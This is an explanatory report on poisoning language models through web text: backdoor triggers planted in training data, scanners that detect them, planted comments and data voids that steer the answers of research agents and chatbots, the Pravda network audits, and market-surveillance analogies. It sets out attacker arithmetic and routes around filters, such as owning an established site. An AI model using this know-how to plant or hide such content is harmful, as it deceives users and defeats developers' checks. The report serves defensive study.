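| Comments in the extracted text | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| After the basic rules | 28.8% | about 1,300 |
| After the English filter | 40.4% | about 530 |
| In the finished dataset | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would still have to place about 6,300 comments. Each site's owner might see only one, but WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so a spam filter shared by many WordPress sites could compare thousands of them. The model developer would also do better to search just after extracting the text, when it contains about 4,600 of the comments, 18 times as many as after filtering.

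Even if a language model worded every comment differently, an odd trigger string would still recur on thousands of unrelated sites, and counting how many domains each rare string appears on could reveal it. This would not work for an ordinary trigger such as a file path, or when the trigger never appears in the training text, as in research that Hu and colleagues cite.

A real campaign might need to be much larger, because the calculation combines two experiments that aren't fully comparable. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments, each part of a longer page, would install a backdoor. If the effect depends on the total amount of planted text, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to place over 200,000.

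The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to change a model's preference. The lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At their survival rates, the company would have to place about 260,000 comments to get a shift of about 2 points after instruction tuning. The 10,000 comments would be copies of 40 texts, about 260 of each, which a search for repeated passages could find. Rewording them would hide the copying, but every comment would still contain the company's name.

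An attacker who owns the pages avoids most of this. He doesn't have to post in comment sections, and because several developers publish their filters, he can write whole pages that pass them. A few hundred pages on a single site might be enough for a simple backdoor. There would be no group of accounts or sites to compare, just as there was almost nothing to compare when one editor invented hundreds of Wikipedia articles.

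The main difficulty for an attacker who uses his own site is getting the pages crawled, because Common Crawl might take few pages from a new site that nobody links to. He could buy links, or an expired domain that already has them. Either might leave a trace, but a much weaker one than thousands of matching comments. The argument from small numbers is therefore sound for an attacker with his own established site, but not for one who depends on other people's pages.

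### Looking for poison in the trained model

A developer who misses the planted text can still examine the model. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* exploits models' tendency to memorise planted examples. It generates text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, so even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would flag none of them about 5% of the time.

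The scanner can only find a trigger that the model reproduces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, a theme with no fixed wording. Only one of the 512 texts the researchers generated from the model was related to the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) allows better tests of such tools. It offers about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and scores each detector on whether it recovers the planted trigger.

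Methods that detect poisoning by reconstructing a trigger have nothing to recover when the poisoning changes a model's preference without one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) confirms it in a test. A scanner that had correctly found the trigger in a publicly released backdoored model flagged none of 18 models that researchers had poisoned without a trigger. Its median score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for clean ones.

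Scanners of this kind therefore complement searches of the data. They work best on backdoors with a fixed trigger, which need the fewest planted documents, but fail on changed preferences, which seem to need far more text and so leave more evidence on the web. Even so, the text that the scanner extracted from each of the 18 models contained fragments of the biased content. Someone who already suspected a particular vitamin brand could search such text for its name, but the name could also appear because the brand is genuinely popular.

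## How planted pages change answers at the moment of retrieval

Shifting a trained model's preferences took thousands of short texts, but a single comment can change an answer through retrieval if it is among the few passages the system fetches for that question.

This might seem hard to arrange, since nobody knows in advance what users will ask, and a research agent splits each question into several searches that it words differently every time. But Zhang and colleagues, who studied such agents, found that related questions keep leading to the same pages, including many that anyone can edit or comment on. They measured this by each page's recurrence:

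recurrence = questions for which the agent's searches return the page / all questions on the topic

The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including how to cancel an internet contract, where to eat Mexican food near Austin and which cryptocurrency to buy. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, and over half of those were Reddit pages. In STORM's searches, 163 user-generated pages came up for at least two questions on the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. In OmniThink's searches, one YouTube video came up for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

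Each topic had one to three original questions and ten rewordings of each. Real users ask more varied questions, so recurrence is probably lower in practice.

### Exposure, citation and mention

A planted comment on one of these pages may still have no effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues recorded exposure if a search returned the altered page to the agent, citation if the finished report gave the page as a source, and mention if the report named the product that the comment promoted. A report can cite the page without naming the product. No report named it without exposure, so:

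P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

The last term is the share of exposed runs in which the report names the product.

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words to the page's 25-word snippet, only when the page was among the results. They posted nothing online. For example, they added a sentence to the snippet for a thread in r/austinfood, recommending Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that does not exist. Co-STORM's report then recommended it alongside real Austin restaurants.

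| One altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Citation, all runs | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Mention, exposed runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Mention, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The range of 38% to 51% applies only to exposed runs, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all reports. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the page, because it stores every snippet. OmniThink keeps only the passages that best match each section of its report, which probably explains why it was harder to influence. Altering three pages instead of one raised mentions to between 33% and 46% of all runs.

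The snippet test favours the manipulator, partly because a search engine decides which part of a long thread to show, and that part often would not include a new comment. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents full Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. The planted words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but the reports still named the product in 30% to 53% of exposed runs, or 18% to 31% of all runs. Neither test allowed for moderators, who might delete the comment before a search engine indexed it.

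Success also depended on the topic. When the altered page reached STORM, its reports always named an invented roadside assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown coins. Questions about common supplements for building muscle or losing weight almost never led to the altered pages. After Reddit moderators complained of covert sellers, the researchers tried 460 questions about more obscure supplements. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports named an invented compound.

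All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current products. Zhang and colleagues did not try to manipulate commercial agents, because they would have had to put false text on the live web. When the commercial agents answered the same 176 questions, user-generated pages made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12%) by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of 748 by OpenAI's agent. A planted Reddit comment is therefore much less likely to appear as a source in OpenAI's reports than in Google's, though OpenAI's agent may read pages that it does not cite.

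### Filtering the planted text

Blocking user-generated sites was the only defence that Zhang and colleagues found effective. They blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which left Co-STORM with an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed in meaning fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

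Blocking may harm the reports more than these results show. The grades mostly reflect how well the agent's model writes, and the other measure does not fully capture what makes first-hand accounts distinctive. Someone who wants to know how hard it is to cancel an internet contract may learn more from other customers than from the company's help page, even if reports based on each get the same grade. The researchers tested blocking only on Co-STORM, and blocking would not stop someone who plants text on his own website.

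They also tried to detect the planted text by its perplexity, comparing 300 altered snippets with 300 genuine ones of similar length. Perplexity filters usually flag high values, because some earlier attacks used garbled text. But the altered snippets had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments. A detector that flagged low perplexity had an AUROC of 0.675, so a usual filter, which flags high perplexity, would score 0.325, worse than chance. Two related methods for recognising machine-written text scored 0.615 and 0.650.

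Reversing the filter would not help much. Because the AUROC is so low and few comments are planted, nearly everyone the reversed filter flagged would be an honest person who writes well.

Asking another language model to check every user-generated snippet would have increased the number of model calls by 7% to 11%. The researchers calculated this increase but did not test the checks' accuracy.

Finally, they looked for signs of manipulation in the reports themselves by comparing each altered report with the one the agent wrote for the same question without planted text. The average similarity in meaning was between 0.86 and 0.89, while unaltered reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80 when compared with each other. A filter that flags unusual reports would therefore miss the altered ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the unaltered reports answered differently worded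 questions. Even so, one extra restaurant hardly changes the overall meaning of a 500-word report. Comparing the restaurants each report recommends would be more sensitive, although an agent may also choose different real restaurants each time it runs.

### Two tests on live products

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes fooling chatbots with a false article. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing the article for his own website. It named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

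Germain had chosen an easy subject with little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for it. The answers may also have changed once other journalists wrote about the test. On 25 February 2026, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's post quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described Germain's article as deliberately fake. This is only weak evidence of a change, because nobody seems to have asked Grok the same question before the coverage.

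Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search tools more systematically, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and several Chinese products. In April 2026 they posted articles on three topics to each of nine sites that accept public posts and that the tools often cited. The topics were an invented engineering method called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles contained invented names and statistics that the researchers could recognise in the tools' answers.

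| Topic | Tools that cited the articles within a week | Answers citing them | Answers repeating invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

These percentages cover only the tools that cited an article on the topic, starting from the day each tool first cited one. Across all ten tools over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

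Besides the made-up concept, Liu and colleagues tried ten other invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television programme and a theme park, with only three posts about each. For nine of the ten, at least one tool cited the posts, and 32% of all answers cited them. The tools apparently misread the name of the remaining subject, a scented storage box. No more than eight tools cited the posts on any one subject, and DeepSeek cited none of the articles or posts in either experiment.

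### Why some planted pages succeed

Much of the difference between topics comes from data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. A planted page on such a subject has few competitors in the search results, which raises the chance of exposure. Once the page reaches the model, a mention is also more likely because the model finds little to contradict it. No other pages covered the Cactus Gravity Protocol, while people had written a great deal about the future of junior programmers.

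The keyboard falls in between. Nobody else had written about it, but a question about which keyboard to buy can also bring up pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues warn that their topics differed in both the kind of question and the amount of competition, so they cannot isolate one cause.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, show that even in a void, success depends heavily on where the page is. They invented 56 claims on which a search found little or nothing, and published a single page about each. One page, for instance, explained why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are all painted red. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% used the page or linked to it:

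| Where the page was | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site that the researchers submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site that they did not submit | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-known travel destinations, an article on an often-cited site appeared in the tools' answers before one on a rarely cited site. One rarely cited site needed 20 posts before a tool used any of them, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citations within a week. Choosing a subject with little existing coverage therefore doesn't help if the search engine doesn't find the page or the tool doesn't select it.

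For Austin restaurants, the planted sentence was on a page that the agents were already retrieving. Many pages cover these restaurants, so data voids do not explain the results. One passage can therefore be enough to change an answer either because it has little competition or because it is on a page that ranks well despite the competition. Marketplace also describes a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant over real brands, but gives too little detail to tell how the page got past its competitors.

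Users can do little to protect themselves by changing how they ask. In Guerra and colleagues' test, the planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning or expressed doubt about it. Sceptical questions raised this to 29% for Gemini and 54% for ChatGPT. A list of search results would at least have shown users that the only page on the subject came from an unfamiliar site.

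### What a detector can use when there is no group

A similarity network can't detect a single comment from one account because it has nothing to compare the comment with. The operator of an AI system can still use its own logs to see how much an answer depends on a single passage.

The operator can start with the pages that recur most often, since a manipulator can gain the most influence through them. STORM's 163 recurring pages come to about 15 per topic, few enough to save regularly and check for new text. A new sentence that recommends an unknown company deserves more attention than an old one that other users have had years to dispute. This monitoring only works for subjects the operator has chosen to watch, and it would miss a newly created page like Germain's.

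For any subject, the operator can check how many of the retrieved pages support each recommendation. Sol Azteca would have had only one, but a good restaurant that opened last month might also have only one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 5 of them planted, and the operator flags the 200 that rest on a single page. Even if all 5 planted recommendations are among those 200, only 2.5% of the flagged recommendations are planted. That is five times the base rate, but far too low to justify deleting the pages. The operator could instead tell the user that the recommendation comes from one Reddit comment. Counting pages also overstates the support for a recommendation if several of the pages depend on the same source.

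In a data void there may be no second source, so the operator cannot tell from a lack of support whether a claim is false or just new or obscure. But the operator can see before answering that the search has found almost nothing else. Guerra and colleagues recommend flagging thinly supported claims without dismissing legitimate content that few people have written about. Flagging would have been a reasonable response to the Cactus Gravity Protocol, since a real engineering method might also have only one page when it is new.

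Checking citations is less useful here. It could have caught the false report of Trump's death, but not the hot-dog claim, because the chatbots repeated exactly what was on Germain's page.

Paid campaigns may publish a group of posts even when one would be enough to change an answer. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese marketing service $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the service had published 13 posts on five sites, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Besides the usual signs, similar text and close timing, the researchers suggest looking for sudden changes in what an account writes about and for citations of very new pages. They did not test how many campaigns these signs would catch or how many honest publishers they would flag.

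Any such check would also have to be fast, because ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the 13 posts within an hour of their delivery. Removing a post does not immediately solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues deleted their own articles on the 11th day of the April test, Doubao continued to cite the made-up concept for at least four more days. It could have avoided this by checking that each page still existed before citing it.

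## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

Investigators have worked out who built the Pravda network's websites, but they disagree about who the intended audience is and whether the sites have changed what chatbots say. Nobody outside the network knows who planted each page or what it was meant to achieve, whereas the researchers in the retrieval experiments knew both.

### How investigators connected the sites

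*Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, started from a single French-language site in 2023 and identified a network of 193. Four more sites, aimed at other Western countries, had the same IP address, page code, layout and external links as the first. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns, had the same icon as the first five and the same odd label, "ZOV", in their code. The remaining 147 had matching layouts and links and covered Russian and Ukrainian localities, which the oldest had done since 2013.

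VIGINUM also noted that the Western and Ukrainian groups used the same hosting company, but the label and the icon are stronger evidence.

The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* names TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, as the network's builder. Archived copies of the older sites credited TigerWeb and gave the e-mail address of its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Twenty-five of the sites were registered less than three minutes apart on one day in 2013, and 30 within a few minutes on a day in 2018. VIGINUM suspects TigerWeb works for a client but could not identify one.

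The sites are clearly coordinated. Unlike the openly partisan publisher with forty domains, they are also inauthentic, because TigerWeb's name has disappeared from them and readers cannot tell that they are all one operation. The French site lists a source under every article, but this does not tell readers who runs the site.

DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that the network expanded into more countries and languages across Europe, Africa and Asia during 2024. DFRLab (2025) puts its total output at more than 3.7 million articles, while ISD counted over 5.8 million on 87 sites. The European Union has since imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko, with little visible effect. In February 2026, more than twenty of the sites reported, without evidence, that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime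 minister of a "catastrophic" situation at the front, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

### Are the sites meant for machines?

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, proposed in February 2025 that the network was engaged in "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. Its researchers were fairly cautious, writing of a "potential intent", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. NewsGuard, by contrast, says it has confirmed that the network targets chatbots, and DFRLab calls this almost certain.

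The main evidence is that the network publishes a great deal but has very few readers. The American Sunlight Project counted about 20,000 articles every 48 hours and found that the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate of 955 monthly visitors for one English-language site, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. DFRLab adds that the network's main English site makes its pages easy for crawlers to find.

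NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that people in Russian propaganda circles had the idea of influencing AI, but it is weaker evidence about TigerWeb, because NewsGuard does not show that Dougan has any say in how the network operates.

TigerWeb's methods are older than chatbots, which complicates the grooming theory. It was registering sites in bulk in 2013, and one of its main services is promoting customers' websites in search results. A site that is easy to crawl is also easy for Google to index. In VIGINUM's 2023 tests, the French site was not among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it topped Google's results for the unusual combination "leader palestine syndicate". The Western sites appeared in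 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, which fits the theory. However, the network had already turned to war propaganda the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

The network may therefore have been built for people who use search engines. Its visitor numbers understate how many people it reaches, because other sites pass its material on. ISD reviewed one page from each of 303 English-language sites that linked to the network, and 81% of the pages treated the linked article as credible. Thirty-four of those sites had more than a million visits a month. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have also steadily cited the network, which may help material from sanctioned outlets such as RT get around restrictions.

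Or the intended audience may be very small. *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* mentions researchers who think the aim is to show Western observers how influential Russia is. If TigerWeb has a client, the client may pay it by the number of articles, whether or not anyone reads them.

Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis of the network's German site by the broadcaster NDR. The site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or more than 700 a day, but averaged only 100 a day in June 2026. That drop is hard to reconcile with a strategy of ever greater volume, but NDR's journalist still concluded that the articles were primarily for chatbots.

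One would expect large output and few direct readers from LLM grooming, but also from automated search spam with a political sponsor. The grooming theory is plausible, but "almost certainly" is too strong.

### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

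The 33.6% is the share of chatbot answers that repeated claims the network had also published, whether or not the network was their source. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated such a claim and 56 linked to the network, including some that debunked the claim. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on the sources from which the network copied the claim.

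*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) reported very different results. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites, and three covered well-known false claims. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the network.

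The two audits' results differ much less on citations than on repeated claims. In NewsGuard's audit, 12% of answers cited the network. In the Harvard study, the network was cited in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions (9%), 20 of 160 answers to the other obscure questions (13%), and none of the 96 answers about well-known claims.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the gap between 34% and 5%, which probably has several causes:

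- **Wording.** NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had banned Donald Trump's social network. The Harvard version asked whether he had banned it, and the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no citations of the network for that question. Two thirds of NewsGuard's questions either assumed the claim or tried to elicit misinformation.
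- **Scoring.** NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. The Harvard researchers counted only answers that confirmed it. About ten of their other answers presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those too would raise 5% only to about 7%, although there may have been similar answers that did not cite the network.
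- **Choice of chatbots.** Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim in the Harvard study. NewsGuard tested six more chatbots and did not publish separate results, so a few poor ones could have raised its average.
- **Timing.** The Harvard test took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, so companies had time to react. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that in May chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. The comparable figure from the first audit, including answers that neither repeated nor debunked a claim, is 52%.

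Both samples also draw on a small number of questions. The 416 Harvard answers came from only 13, so a different 13 could have given a noticeably different result.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a third audit, in which ISD asked four chatbots about topics rather than specific false claims. The questions, in five languages, covered NATO, peace talks, conscription, refugees and war crimes. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the 300 answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Wording mattered here too, with state-attributed sources appearing in 11% of answers for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded sources for a fixed opinion.

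More recent audits have mostly looked beyond Pravda. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The test produced about 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected them in some way. OpenAI objected that its tested model had been retired and was never the public version of ChatGPT.

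*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), found much higher rates in October. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. But GDI had deliberately chosen subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and contested claims are not always false.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims | Cited the Pravda network |
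|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 450 | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 10 obscure questions and 3 on well-known claims | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 5 broad subjects | 300 | Not measured | Under 1% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims by another Russian group | About 3,000 | 17% | Not measured |
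| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70%, including contested claims | Not given |

In NDR's own small test, answers to two of 30 questions cited the network. None of the 2026 tests repeats the 2025 questions, so they cannot show whether chatbots have improved.

### Data voids or deliberate grooming?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, because the network appeared only when a question was so narrow that reputable sites had not covered it. If grooming had worked, they argue, the network should appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

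This is good evidence against the idea that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say. The overall citation rate depends on the mix of questions:

overall rate = share of narrow questions × rate for narrow questions + share of other questions × rate for other questions

Ten of the 13 Harvard questions were narrow, and 10.6% of the answers to those cited the network. No answers to the other three, which were about well-known claims, cited it, so the overall rate was 8%. If only one question in a hundred were that narrow and the rate for the rest were zero, the overall rate would be about 0.1%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask such narrow questions, and the results for three broad questions don't prove that the rate for all broad questions is zero.

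The evidence against deliberate manipulation is weaker. A data void explains how a page gets into an AI system's answer but not why someone published it, so a page that fills a void may also have been published to groom AI systems. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes false stories that spread through fringe sites until AI systems repeat them because little else exists on the subject. Inventing an event creates such a void, because no newspaper will have reported that the event didn't happen. This was the case before someone falsely claimed that Zelensky had banned Truth Social.

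Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a reasonable argument that the network does not target voids carefully, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them anyway. This would explain why the French site succeeded with unusual searches and failed with broad ones.

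The network's operators may therefore want to influence chatbots but succeed only where their content has no competition. The Harvard study tested the network's effect, so it can't show what the operators intended.

### Archived, trained on, repeated

The chatbots in these audits could search the web, so a false answer may have come from a page they had just retrieved rather than from their training data. In April 2026, DFRLab audited Common Crawl, a web archive used to train AI models. The archive held 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure equals only about 0.002% of the number of items in a single monthly release.

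DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, had learned from archived pages by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Recent News, a site in another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

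The RT result is strong evidence that the article was in Llama's training data, though Meta may have got it from somewhere other than Common Crawl. The failure with the other site is harder to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but a model can also learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, especially if the text appeared only once in the training data.

The test does not measure Pravda's influence, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already "compromised" training data is therefore based on Llama reproducing material from RT and some press releases distributed through a Chinese network of sites.

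Even a memorised article may not change what a chatbot tells people. Llama continued the RT story when given the first sentence, as it might continue a famous speech, but DFRLab did not report whether the model would claim that the laboratories existed if asked. Instruction tuning could also change its answer, as it did in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

| Material | Archived by Common Crawl | Evidence of training | Evidence of changed answers |
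|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English-language articles | Not testable with this model | Chatbots cite it, probably through retrieval |
| RT article on laboratories | At least 17 copies | Llama reproduced it | Not tested |
| Reliable Recent News | Nearly 10,000 pages | Llama did not reproduce it | Not tested |

To fill part of this gap, DFRLab cites the experiment that needed only 250 documents, and says that this number is enough to compromise the answers of very large models. Centrum.cz stretches the result further, claiming that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. But the experiment installed a backdoor with a rare trigger, and Pravda articles contain no such trigger. Changing what a model says about a well-covered war probably takes far more text.

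The 40,000 articles might still be enough to teach a model something about subjects that nobody else covers. DFRLab expects the effect to be greater in languages with less training data, which is plausible but untested.

### What a blocklist catches

A developer or search operator can block the network's known domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, reports that the model's developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic.

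Blocking is useful against repetition within the network. It would have removed all twenty-odd reports of the supposed call to Belgium's prime minister, so a system could not have mistaken them for independent confirmation. A rule that covers a main domain also catches every new subdomain, which makes NewsGuard's warning about new sites appearing overnight somewhat less serious. New main domains are a greater problem. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* found that the network had expanded significantly within weeks of VIGINUM's report, so any blocklist copied from that report would already have needed an update.

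A blocklist cannot catch the same claims on other sites. The network copies from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and state media, which also publish elsewhere. In ISD's test, ChatGPT answered questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, so a block on RT's domain would have missed it. Blocking every site that relays the network would do far more damage, because it would also block *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, where ISD found pages that treated the network's articles as credible.

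The blocked pages are still useful as a reference collection. A developer could compare the rest of a dataset with them, using MinHash to find copies such as the reposted RT article and an embedding model to find translations and rewordings. The developer would need to check the matches, because they would include fact-checks that quote a false claim and newspaper articles that honestly report what a Russian agency said.

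## Whether market surveillance methods transfer

Investigators traced the Pravda sites to a company in Crimea but could not establish whether it had a client. A regulator who suspects a share trader can request customer records from brokers, who have to supply them. Some tricks on the web resemble ones that exchanges and regulators have dealt with for decades, so market surveillance is an obvious place to look for methods. Whether those methods work on web data depends on what records they need.

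### Three kinds of market manipulation

Wash trading means trading with oneself, or with a partner, to make an asset look more popular than it is. Suppose a man sells a coin from one of his accounts to another for $100 and then sells it back. The exchange reports two trades worth $200 in total, but apart from fees he has what he had before. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) quotes a US regulatory definition under which wash trades give the appearance of buying and selling, but the trader takes no market risk and his position does not change.

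Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. Exchanges display unfilled offers to buy and sell in an order book, which other traders read as a sign of demand. A spoofer who wants to sell might place large orders to buy, wait for others to raise their bids, sell to them, and cancel the large orders. If he spreads the false orders over several prices, regulators call it layering. The United States banned spoofing in 2010, according to *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025).

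In a pump-and-dump scheme, a manipulator talks up an asset he owns and then sells it. Byrd notes that US law has treated these schemes as fraud since at least 1934.

### How surveillance works

Regulators who monitor share trading have unusually good records. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) describes it as a way to track all activity in listed securities across US markets. Before the trail existed, regulators had to combine records from separate systems. The SEC says this made it impractical to follow an order from start to finish, because brokers may split it and send the parts to several markets.

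The trail has been fully running since July 2024. It is US regulators' only source of order-level data across markets, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Brokers must also synchronise their clocks, timestamp their records, and report completely and accurately, according to *Consolidated Audit Trail* by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Without synchronised clocks, nobody could tell whether a trader cancelled an order before or after a trade on another exchange.

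European rules require trading venues and professional intermediaries to have systems for detecting suspicious orders. The European Commission (2016) adds that venues should be able to replay the order book, so an analyst can see what other traders saw at each moment. Firms report their suspicions to the national regulator using a standard template, the suspicious transaction and order report. It can cover cancelled or altered orders as well as completed trades, according to the glossary entry *Suspicious transaction and order report (STOR)*. National regulators also exchange transaction reports through a shared computer system that dates from 2007, according to the *Final Report* of ESMA, the European Union's markets authority. ESMA's *Final Report STOR MiCA Article 92(2)* (2024) contains similar draft rules for detecting and reporting suspicious activity in crypto-assets.

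An investigation typically goes as follows:

1. Exchanges and brokers record every order, change, cancellation and trade, with its time and account.
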